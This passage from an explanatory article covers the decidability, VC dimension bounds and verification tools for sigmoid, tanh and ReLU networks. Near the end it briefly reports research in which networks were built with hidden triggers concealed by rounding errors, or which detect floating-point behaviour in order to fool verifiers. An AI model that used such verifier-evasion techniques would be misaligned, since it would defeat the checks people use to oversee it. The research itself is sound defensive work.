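Allowing a margin of error does not help with Bournez and colleagues' iterated ReLU networks. Reachability for these networks is undecidable when the number of rounds is unlimited, even if the starting box is a single rational point, so the undecidability does not come from searching over inputs. They also state that no algorithm can approximate the worst output over all rounds, even with a fixed error just below ¼.

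The network stores a string of zeros and ones as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for zero and the digit 3 for one. The string 011, for example, becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so a continuous function can distinguish them. To move on to the next digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit that it has just read:

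4 · 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4.

The same step multiplies any error by 4. After 20 steps, an error is about 10^12 times larger, so no fixed precision is enough for an unlimited number of steps. ReLU networks avoid this problem because they can carry out these steps exactly.

With a fixed limit on the number of rounds, the two searches still work. For smooth activations, the tolerant problem also stays NP-complete if the query writes this limit in unary, as a string of that length. The complexity is unknown if the limit is written in binary, and the known method would then need an impractical amount of precision. Bournez and colleagues believe, without proof, that limited iteration is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, because such networks cannot magnify digits.

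## What do the finiteness theorems say about how much a sigmoid network can learn?

A sigmoid network of fixed size can be trained to fit every possible labelling of only a limited number of points, and this limit is at most polynomial in the size of the network. Both facts follow from theorems of Wilkie and Khovanskii, without assuming any unproved conjecture. They limit how many different behaviours the network can have, but do not determine whether it has a particular one.

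### Shattering

A verification query has fixed weights and an unknown input, whereas training starts from known example inputs and searches for weights.

Suppose a single neuron with two inputs accepts the point (x₁, x₂) when σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) > ½. This is equivalent to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, so the accepted points lie on one side of a line. There are eight ways to label the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) as accepted or rejected, and for each one some line separates the accepted points from the rejected ones. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of the set. Lines can therefore shatter these three points, but they cannot shatter any set of four. For example, if the four points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

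The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. The neuron above has VC dimension 3.

If a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension d, a finite number of examples is enough to reliably estimate the error rates of all its classifiers at once. With on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² independently drawn examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every classifier's error rate on the examples is within ε of its true error rate. This holds for any distribution of examples. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for all distributions.

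### Why o-minimality makes the dimension finite

"The network with weights w accepts the input x" is a formula of R_exp in which both the weights and the input are now variables. Suppose first that only one weight can change. Because R_exp is o-minimal, the values of that weight for which the network accepts a given input form a finite union of points and intervals. Van den Dries's uniform bound gives a single number N such that, for every input, this union consists of at most N points and intervals.

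V inputs give V such sets, with at most 2NV endpoints in total. These endpoints cut the line of possible weights into at most 4NV + 1 pieces, and the labels do not change within a piece. The network can therefore produce at most 4NV + 1 labellings, while shattering requires 2^V. With N = 10, it cannot shatter nine inputs, because that requires 512 labellings and it can produce at most 361. For W weights, a similar argument with higher-dimensional pieces limits the number of labellings to a constant times V^W, which is also less than 2^V once V is large enough.

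Michael Laskowski proved the general theorem for o-minimal structures in 1992, and Macintyre and Sontag showed in 1993 that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension. Their proofs use only the existence of a bound such as N, so they work even though no known algorithm decides which sentences are true in R_exp.

The theorem also covers networks that mix activations, as long as one o-minimal structure defines all of them (*On sample complexity of neural networks*, 2019). The structure must be shared because combining two o-minimal structures can produce one that is not o-minimal. In 2026, Kratsios and colleagues extended the result to every feedforward network built from definable parts, including attention layers. Networks with the exact GELU also have finite VC dimension, although no known conjecture gives a decision procedure for them.

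### An S-shaped activation with infinite VC dimension

Being smooth and S-shaped is not enough. Sontag showed in 1992 that some analytic, increasing activation functions give infinite VC dimension. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, present an example of the form

s(z) = σ(z) + c·z³·e^(−z²)·sin z.

If c is positive and small enough, s increases from 0 to 1, curving upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, as the sigmoid does. Now take a network with one input x and two neurons, which accepts x when s(ax) + s(−ax) > 1. Only a can change. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the sigmoid parts cancel:

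s(ax) + s(−ax) − 1 = 2c·(ax)³·e^(−a²x²)·sin(ax).

For positive a and x, this has the same sign as sin(ax), so a single number a can encode any list of labels. To make the network accept 1, reject 2 and accept 4, we write 0 for "accept" and 1 for "reject", add a final 1, and read the result as the binary fraction 0.0101, which is 5/16. We then set a = 2π · 5/16 = 5π/8. The sines of a, 2a and 4a are about 0.92, −0.71 and 1, which have the required signs. Doubling the input moves the next binary digit to the front, so the same method works for any number of inputs in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

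The function s violates the o-minimality hypothesis. The equation s(z) + s(−z) = 1 holds exactly when z is a multiple of π, so a formula with s defines an infinite set of isolated points.

For the input 4 above, the sum exceeds 1 by about 1.6 × 10^(−24) times c, a difference from 1 far too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. Anthony and Bartlett remark that it seems unnatural for an arbitrarily small change of the activation to affect how networks learn in practice. They also show that if we replace s by a close approximation made of polynomial pieces, the VC dimension is finite and fairly small.

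### Khovanskii's bound

O-minimality guarantees that the VC dimension is finite but gives no useful estimate of it. For that, one needs to know how many solutions a system of exponential equations can have. Take n equations in n unknowns, where each equation is a polynomial in the unknowns and in q exponentials of linear functions of them. If the polynomials have degrees d₁, …, dₙ, the number of nondegenerate (that is, nonsingular) solutions is at most

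2^(q(q−1)/2) · d₁·…·dₙ · (d₁ + … + dₙ + 1)^q.

This bound is the zero-dimensional case of a theorem from Khovanskii's 1991 book, quoted in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (Karpinski and Macintyre, 1997). Without exponentials, it reduces to Bézout's bound d₁·…·dₙ for polynomials. Khovanskii's original announcement, *On a Class of Systems of Transcendental Equations* (Hovanskii, 1980), gives a weaker bound for polynomials with few terms, (n + 2)^k · 2^(k(k+1)/2), where k is the number of different terms.

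For e^x = x + 2, we have n = q = d₁ = 1, so the bound is 2, and the equation does have two solutions. The proof in this case shows how the general one works. We replace e^x by a new unknown u, so the solutions are the points where the line u = x + 2 crosses the curve u = e^x. Along the line, the difference e^x − u has derivative e^x − 1, which equals u − 1 at every crossing. At two successive crossings this derivative has opposite signs, so u − 1 is zero somewhere between them. But u = 1 at only one point of the line, so there are at most two crossings.

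The condition u = 1 contains no exponential. In general, Khovanskii replaces the exponentials with new unknowns one at a time, until only polynomials remain and Bézout's theorem applies. These replacements raise the degrees, and the final bound is usually much larger than the actual number of solutions. For a network with one input and two sigmoid neurons, such as the running example, multiplying out the denominators turns "output = threshold" into a polynomial equation of degree 2 in two exponentials. The formula gives a bound of 2 · 2 · 3² = 36 solutions. Unless the output is constant, there are at most three, because the equation sets a sum of four exponential terms equal to zero, and such a sum has fewer zeros than terms.

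*Counting Isolated Roots of Trinomial Systems in the Plane and Beyond* (Li, Rojas and Wang, 2000) gives a more extreme comparison for systems of two three-term polynomial equations in two unknowns. Writing the positive unknowns as e^s and e^t turns these into exponential equations. Khovanskii's bound, with q = 5, is 2^10 · 3^5 = 248,832 solutions, and the 1980 formula gives about 34 million. The true maximum is 5. Khovanskii had already suspected that his bound was far too large, and mentioned a conjecture by Kushnirenko that would have given 4 here, but the example with five solutions refutes it.

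The 1980 theorem applies to all Pfaffian functions, with a bound that depends on three measures of their complexity: the length of the chain of functions, the highest degree of the polynomials that express the chain's derivatives, and the degree of the Pfaffian function as a polynomial in the variables and the chain. For the sigmoid, these are 1, 2 and 1, because σ′ = σ − σ². Tanh has the same values. Arctan needs a chain of length 2 with derivatives of degree 3, because its derivative g = 1/(1 + z²) satisfies g′ = −2z·g².

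*Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) uses these bounds to study whether a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function by adjusting only its weights. Some activations that involve sine make this possible. Most common activations without sine or cosine do not, because Khovanskii's theorem limits how often such a network's output can oscillate.

### Counting sign patterns

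In lecture notes from 1993, Maass asked whether the VC dimension of a sigmoid network is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Karpinski and Macintyre later proved that it is. Suppose the network has W weights, including biases, and k neurons, including the output.

1. Fix V inputs. For each of them, the weights that put the output exactly at the threshold form a surface in W-dimensional space. The V surfaces cut this space into cells, and all weights in one cell produce the same labels. To shatter the inputs, the network needs at least 2^V cells.
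2. Some labellings might occur only on a surface and not inside a cell. Karpinski and Macintyre therefore shift the surfaces by tiny amounts. By Sard's theorem, almost every shift makes the surfaces cross without touching tangentially, and then no more than W of them meet at any point.
3. A theorem of Warren limits the number of cells. One counts the connected pieces of every intersection of at most W surfaces and adds 1 for the whole space.
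4. If each intersection has at most B pieces, combining these facts gives V ≤ 2·log₂B + 16W.

For the neuron with two inputs, the weights w₁, w₂ and b form a three-dimensional space, and each input point gives a plane in it. Four input points give four planes, with at most six lines where two planes meet and at most four points where three meet. The planes therefore divide the space into at most 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 cells, one too few for the 16 labellings of four input points.

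For a sigmoid network, B comes from Khovanskii's theorem. As in the translation of a query into R_exp, Karpinski and Macintyre give every intermediate value its own variable. An intersection can involve W different inputs, and each neuron has a different value on each of them, so there are about Wk exponentials. The factor 2^(q(q−1)/2) then has an exponent of about (Wk)²/2, and the VC dimension is at most about (Wk)². Anthony and Bartlett give the explicit bound

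(Wk)² + 11·Wk·log₂(18·Wk²)

for networks whose output neuron uses a threshold instead of a sigmoid. The running example's architecture has seven weights and biases, including one for the output, and three neurons. The formula gives about 2,785. The true VC dimension is at most 4, since a network whose output crosses the threshold at most three times cannot alternately accept and reject five points on a line.

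For the earlier network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound is about 8 × 10^13. No one trains such a network on that many examples. Anthony and Bartlett point out that networks often predict well after training on fewer examples than they have weights, and VC dimension does not explain this. One reason may be that the guarantee covers every distribution, including artificial ones. They therefore also study how far the outputs are from the threshold, which leads to bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

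A network that could compute every Boolean function of n inputs, given suitable weights, would shatter all 2ⁿ input strings. Karpinski and Macintyre concluded from the polynomial bound that no sigmoid network of polynomial size can do this.

### Quadratic lower bounds

Pascal Koiran and Sontag proved in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* that some sigmoid networks with W weights have a VC dimension of order W². Such a network can fit arbitrary labels on far more points than it has weights, because each weight is a real number and can encode many bits.

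Anthony and Bartlett describe a later version of the construction, in which each of N weights stores M labels as the binary digits of a fraction. The input selects a weight and a digit. To read the binary fraction 0.1011, a neuron first tests whether the fraction is at least ½. It is, so the first digit is 1. The network then doubles the fraction and subtracts that digit, leaving 0.011, and repeats the test to read the next digit. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, the network has 1,993 weights and 200 layers, and it shatters 100,000 points.

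Sigmoid neurons can approximate both operations. For a large number R, σ(Rz) is close to a step from 0 to 1, and 4R·(σ(z/R) − ½) is close to z. The set of points is finite, so a large enough R leaves all the labels unchanged.

Neurons that output only 0 or 1 cannot pass on the remaining digits. Maass, in *Neural nets with superlinear VC-dimension*, showed that the largest VC dimension for networks of these threshold neurons is of order W·log W. ReLU neurons can pass on real numbers, but their networks compute piecewise polynomial functions, which makes the upper bound much smaller than for the sigmoid. The table gives the bounds for a network with L layers, up to constant factors. The lower bounds hold for suitably chosen networks.

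| Activation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| threshold | W·log W | W·log W |
| ReLU | W·L·log(W/L) | W·L·log W |
| sigmoid | W·L | W²·k² |
| Sontag's example | infinite | infinite |

The upper bound for ReLU, from Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian (2019), improves on the older bound W·L·log W + W·L² for all activations made of a fixed number of polynomial pieces. For the sigmoid, L and k can both be proportional to W, in which case the lower bound is of order W² and the upper bound is of order W⁴.

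### Has the gap narrowed?

No better upper bound for general sigmoid networks seems to have appeared since 1997, though Karpinski and Macintyre expected a variant of their method to give one. Their survey *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks* also discusses what prevents an optimal bound of order W·log W. Koiran and Sontag's result rules out a W·log W bound for deep networks, but not a bound of order W².

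*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) still gives a bound of W²k² for the standard sigmoid, and *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* (2026) uses Karpinski and Macintyre's method for tanh. There is a similar gap in the bounds for graph neural networks. For p parameters and graphs with N vertices, *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) proves a bound of order p⁴N² for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, while the bound for piecewise polynomial activations grows only slightly faster than linearly in p. The paper attributes the difference to the "current limitations of mathematics", not to the networks.

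The bound is much better for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, each with at most N inputs, when the inputs are integers between −D and D. Anthony and Bartlett replace each hidden weight w by the variable e^(−w), which turns the exponentials into powers of these variables and leaves only polynomials. The VC dimension is then at most 2W·log₂(60ND). A similar substitution makes verification decidable for one hidden layer.

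The gap also limits what computer scientists can prove about circuit size. The selection function takes n bits and an address, and returns the bit at that address. If a sigmoid network with k neurons computes it, fixing the n bits turns the network into a classifier of addresses. Different choices of the bits produce all 2ⁿ labellings, so the VC dimension of these classifiers is at least n. Changing the bits only changes the neurons' biases, so we only need to count k parameters. The bound W²k² then gives n ≤ k⁴, up to a constant, so k must be at least of order n^(1/4). The best known network uses about √n neurons, and an upper bound of order W² for the VC dimension would prove this optimal.

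*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the best lower bound for sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights, n^(1/4), had not improved since the 1990s. The paper raises the bound to n/log n for networks of depth two, which is nearly optimal at that depth, but does not improve the general VC bound.

### Why counting does not decide

Khovanskii's bound depends on the number of unknowns, the number of exponentials and the degrees, but not on the coefficients. For example, it is 2 for every equation of the form e^x = x + c, although the equation has two solutions if c > 1, one degenerate solution if c = 1, and none if c < 1. A verifier has to distinguish these cases. It could do so with an algorithm that computed the exact number of solutions, but not with an upper bound of 2, which is consistent with all three.

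The same applies to the cells in weight space. Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem limits how many labellings a network can produce. But deciding whether any weights produce a particular labelling is a training problem, and Hankala and colleagues showed that exact training can be as hard as Tarski's problem.

The exact VC dimension of a given architecture is difficult to compute. "The network shatters some set of V inputs" is an existential sentence of R_exp: there are V inputs and 2^V lists of weights, one for each labelling of those inputs. With an algorithm for deciding such sentences, one could test every V up to Karpinski and Macintyre's bound and take the largest for which the sentence is true. Without one, a search can still confirm that a network shatters V points if its output bias is adjustable, because a small change in the bias moves every output off the threshold and leaves only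 strict inequalities. Showing that the network shatters no larger set requires a proof, such as the count of zeros for two neurons, and no known method produces one for every architecture.

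## What do these results mean for verification tools and for claims about them?

No current tool is guaranteed to settle every query about a sigmoid, tanh or GELU network. If a sound tool reports that such a network is safe, it has proved this over the real numbers. But a tool may run out of time, answer "unknown", or report a violation that holds only up to a tolerance. Tarski's problem is rarely the reason a tool fails to settle a query, since the same tools also run out of time on ReLU networks, for which an exact algorithm exists.

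### Branch and bound

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound. For each neuron, such a tool calculates an interval containing the pre-activation and encloses the activation function on that interval between two straight lines. Combining the lines from all layers gives a linear upper bound on the output. If this bound stays below the threshold on the whole input region, the network is safe. Otherwise the tool splits an interval and tries again with tighter lines.

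Finitely many splits are enough for ReLU, but the sigmoid always leaves some gap between the lines. The gap does not always matter. In the running example, f(x) = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the claim f ≤ 0 is a boundary case that interval bounds alone never prove. Two lines prove it without any splitting:

- σ(z) ≤ 0.7311 + 0.1966·(z − 1) for z between −1 and 1, which is the tangent at z = 1;
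- σ(x) ≥ 0.5 + 0.2311·x for x between 0 and 1, which is the chord.

Setting z = 2x − 1 and subtracting gives f(x) ≤ 0.1622·(x − 1), which is never positive. But the exact coefficients are transcendental. A program that rounds them in the safe direction gets a bound slightly above 0 at x = 1, so it cannot finish the proof.

Even with exact coefficients, a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately cannot prove the claim σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), an upper line for σ(−x) is 1 minus a lower line for σ(x). The upper bound on the sum is therefore 1 plus the gap between an upper and a lower line for σ(x). This gap is positive somewhere in every cell, so the bound exceeds 1 there and the verifier keeps splitting forever. The exact method for one sigmoid layer proves the claim by algebra.

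The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, handles smooth activations with a splitting method called GenBaB, which its developers presented in 2024 and tested on networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, while "unknown", a crash or a timeout scores 0, so returning "unknown" is better than giving an unreliable answer. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The organizers counted one of its results as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. It failed to solve 40 of the 200 queries about two ReLU networks for CIFAR-100 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per query.

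These scores are weaker evidence about smooth activations. Sigmoid, softmax and trigonometric functions appear in only a few benchmarks, and the benchmark overview does not list GELU. The two benchmarks designed to catch false proofs, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, contain only ReLU networks. The vision transformer benchmark's creators removed most queries with known counterexamples and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

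Some tools also give answers that are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and optimizes from the most promising ones, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". One of the methods in NNV gives only probabilistic guarantees. Even a sound method guarantees its answers only if the code implements it correctly. Developers used the coding assistant Claude Code to create vibecheck, the second-placed tool, in two months. The organizers counted none of its results as incorrect.

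### Solvers with a tolerance

The best-known δ-complete solver is dReal, which Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke presented in 2013. It accepts formulas with e^x, sine and many other functions, as long as all variables have bounds. It gives one of two answers:

- "unsat" means that the formula has no solution, so a safety query with this answer is settled exactly;
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution if every equation and inequality may be off by δ.

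In theory dReal always halts, but the number of cells it must examine can grow exponentially. If positive outputs are forbidden in the running example, the network is safe, but dReal may still return "δ-sat" for every δ because the output at x = 1 is exactly 0.

The tolerance applies to the equation of every neuron, not only to the output. Isac and colleagues distinguish this from a tolerance on the output alone and leave the relation between the two for future work. A small tolerance on each equation can change the output a lot. In a chain of 20 neurons that each compute σ(8y − 4) from the previous value y, an input of ½ makes every neuron output exactly ½. If every equation can be off by up to 0.001, the first neuron can output slightly more than ½, each of the next few roughly doubles the excess, and the last can exceed 0.97. A solver with δ = 0.001 could therefore return "δ-sat" for the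 query of whether the output reaches 0.9. A tolerance of 10^(−7) would rule this out.

Bournez and colleagues proved that verification with a gap is NP-complete, but their theorem allows an error only in the output, so it does not apply to the problem that dReal solves.

### Solvers that add lines step by step

SMT solvers decide whether a combination of conditions about numbers and other data has a solution. In 2017, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues extended the solver MathSAT to exponentials and trigonometric functions by a method called incremental linearization. The solver cvc5 uses a similar method. In outline, it works as follows:

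1. Replace each e^z by a new variable u and solve the remaining conditions.
2. If they have no solution, neither does the original formula, and the answer is exact.
3. If they have one, compare the proposed u with e^z. Suppose the solver proposes z = 1 and u = 1.5. The line u ≥ 1 + z lies below the exponential curve and excludes this pair, so the solver adds it as a condition and returns to step 2. If u is too large, it adds a chord above the curve instead.

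The solver may also add general facts, such as that e^z increases with z. This fact and ordinary algebra are enough to settle the boundary case in the running example, since 2x − 1 ≤ x on the input region.

Confirming that a solution exists is harder. The solver usually produces rational candidate values, but e^z is irrational for every rational z except 0, so these values almost never satisfy the equations exactly. The 2017 method accepts a candidate only if the conditions hold for every function that stays within the calculated bounds on e^z. In 2022, Cimatti and other co-authors added the topological degree test, which can show that an exact solution lies near an approximate one. Neither test succeeds on every formula that has a solution. If the tests keep failing, the solver returns "unknown" or runs until its time limit.

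### The network that actually runs

All these guarantees are about networks that compute with real numbers. The exact output of a sigmoid neuron is always below 1, so a network of one such neuron is safe if outputs of 1 or more are forbidden. But σ(20) is only about 2 × 10^(−9) below 1, and 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 6 × 10^(−8) apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives exactly 1, which is forbidden.

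The competition judges counterexamples by such a rounded calculation. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organizers compute its output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output is forbidden, the counterexample can count against tools that reported the network safe. If the output misses the forbidden region by at most 10^(−4), the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools are not penalized. In earlier years the organizers relaxed the conditions, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

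Ladner and colleagues point out that their reference calculation may differ from the real-number network that many verification algorithms assume. If ONNX Runtime rounds σ(20) to 1, a tool with a correct proof about the real-valued neuron would lose 150 points.

Researchers have produced such failures on purpose. In a 2021 paper, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard adjusted the brightness of images until a complete verifier could only just certify ReLU classifiers on them. They then found images within the certified distance that the networks misclassified when run. In the same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger that rounding errors concealed from the verifier. In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier the team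 tested.

Careful rounding inside the verifier can guarantee that the calculated bounds contain the real-valued output, but the deployed program's output may still fall outside them. A proof over the reals carries over to the deployed program if its margin is larger than the program's total rounding error, which requires a separate bound. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is the only competing tool described as sound for floating-point arithmetic, and only for calculations on a CPU.

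If the rounding and the order of operations are fixed, the deployed network is a function on a finite set, so trying every input decides any query about it, whatever the activation. A network with one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer can check quickly. Trying every input is infeasible for images. The vision transformer benchmark allows each of an image's 3,072 colour values to change by up to 1/255. Even if we count only ordinary images, whose colour values are multiples of 1/255, each value has up to three choices, which gives up to about 10^1466 images.

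For floating-point numbers of a fixed length, the problem is in NP, because a forbidden input is a short certificate. Quantized networks compute with integers of limited length. Isac and colleagues cite a result of Thomas Henzinger and colleagues that verifying these networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification may refer to individual bits. Unless NP = PSPACE, this can hold only if the integers may have far more digits than the query has symbols, which is possible if the query gives their length in binary.

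### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The table sorts the results by what they claim. All weights are rational.

| Claim | Queries to which it applies |
|---|---|
| undecidable | sine and squaring neurons with unbounded inputs; ReLU networks iterated without a limit |
| not known to be decidable | sigmoid and tanh networks of arbitrary depth; exact GELU |
| decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | sigmoid, tanh, softmax and SiLU networks of any depth, but not exact GELU |
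| decidable but intractable in the worst case, if P ≠ NP | ReLU networks; polynomial activations; one sigmoid layer with separate conditions on inputs and outputs; floating-point networks |
| decidable up to a tolerance | every computable activation, including GELU, with bounded inputs |

Deep sigmoid networks appear in the second, third and fifth rows without contradiction. A proof that they belong in the first row would also refute Schanuel's conjecture.

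A decidable problem can still be too hard to solve in practice. Abrahamsen and colleagues mention the problem of finding the smallest square that holds eleven unit squares without overlap. A fairly short formula over the real field expresses whether a square of a given size is large enough, so Tarski's algorithm could compute the smallest side length to any desired accuracy. Yet in 2021 that length was known only to lie between about 3.788 and 3.878.

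The form of a specification can also change which row a query belongs to. The LinearizeNN benchmark asks whether a network's output stays close to a linear function of its input. The benchmark's network has an extra connection that carries the inputs to the output layer, because the query format could not compare inputs with outputs. This network has no sigmoid neurons, but the same comparison for a network with one sigmoid layer would fall outside the theorem that shows verification is decidable for such networks.

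### Four published wordings

Abrahamsen and colleagues cite Richardson's theorem to say that computations with analytic functions "may be undecidable", and they apply this to training with sigmoid neurons. But the theorem does not cover the sigmoid, and a problem outside ∃R can still be decidable.

Isac and colleagues write in their introduction that verification with smooth and piecewise-smooth activations is equivalent to Tarski's problem, but they prove this only for networks that may also use NLReLU. They also write that they know of no algorithm guaranteed to halt with a correct answer on such networks, although they cite the theorem showing that verification is decidable for one hidden layer. Their statement would be accurate if it were limited to algorithms that handle networks of arbitrary depth. They say that their results imply a fundamental difference in hardness between piecewise-linear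 and piecewise-smooth networks. Equivalence to Tarski's problem does not establish such a difference, because that problem is open and may turn out to be decidable.

Kojelis and Lutz correctly state that verification with sigmoid neurons is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds, but they credit the result to Isac and colleagues, whose paper does not mention the conjecture. The result follows from Ivanov and colleagues' translation and Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem.

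Bournez and colleagues write that for smooth activations such as tanh, decidability "rests on contested hypotheses". The hypothesis is Schanuel's conjecture, which is unproved but hardly contested. They add that exact verification quickly falls outside the classical complexity classes. This is also unproved, and the problem could still lie in PSPACE. They also list α,β-CROWN among the complete verifiers. It is complete for ReLU networks, if we ignore rounding and time limits, but not for tanh networks.

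### What "complete" can mean for smooth activations

Isac and colleagues call an algorithm complete if it halts on every query. No known verifier for sigmoid or tanh networks of arbitrary depth is unconditionally complete. Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure is complete if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and the exact method for one sigmoid layer is complete without assuming any conjecture.

A branch-and-bound tool can be complete even for GELU, in the weaker sense that it certifies every safe network. This holds if the input region is a closed box, the specification forbids all outputs greater than or equal to some threshold c, and repeated splitting makes the computed bounds arbitrarily tight. The outputs of a safe network then stay below c by some positive margin, so the tool eventually certifies the network.

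A tool that calculates with fixed 32-bit or 64-bit precision doesn't meet the third condition, because rounding limits how tight its bounds can become. The developers of a branch-and-bound tool for tanh networks could therefore accurately claim: "With unlimited time and precision, our verifier proves every query on a closed box where the largest output is below the threshold. It may run forever if the largest output equals the threshold."
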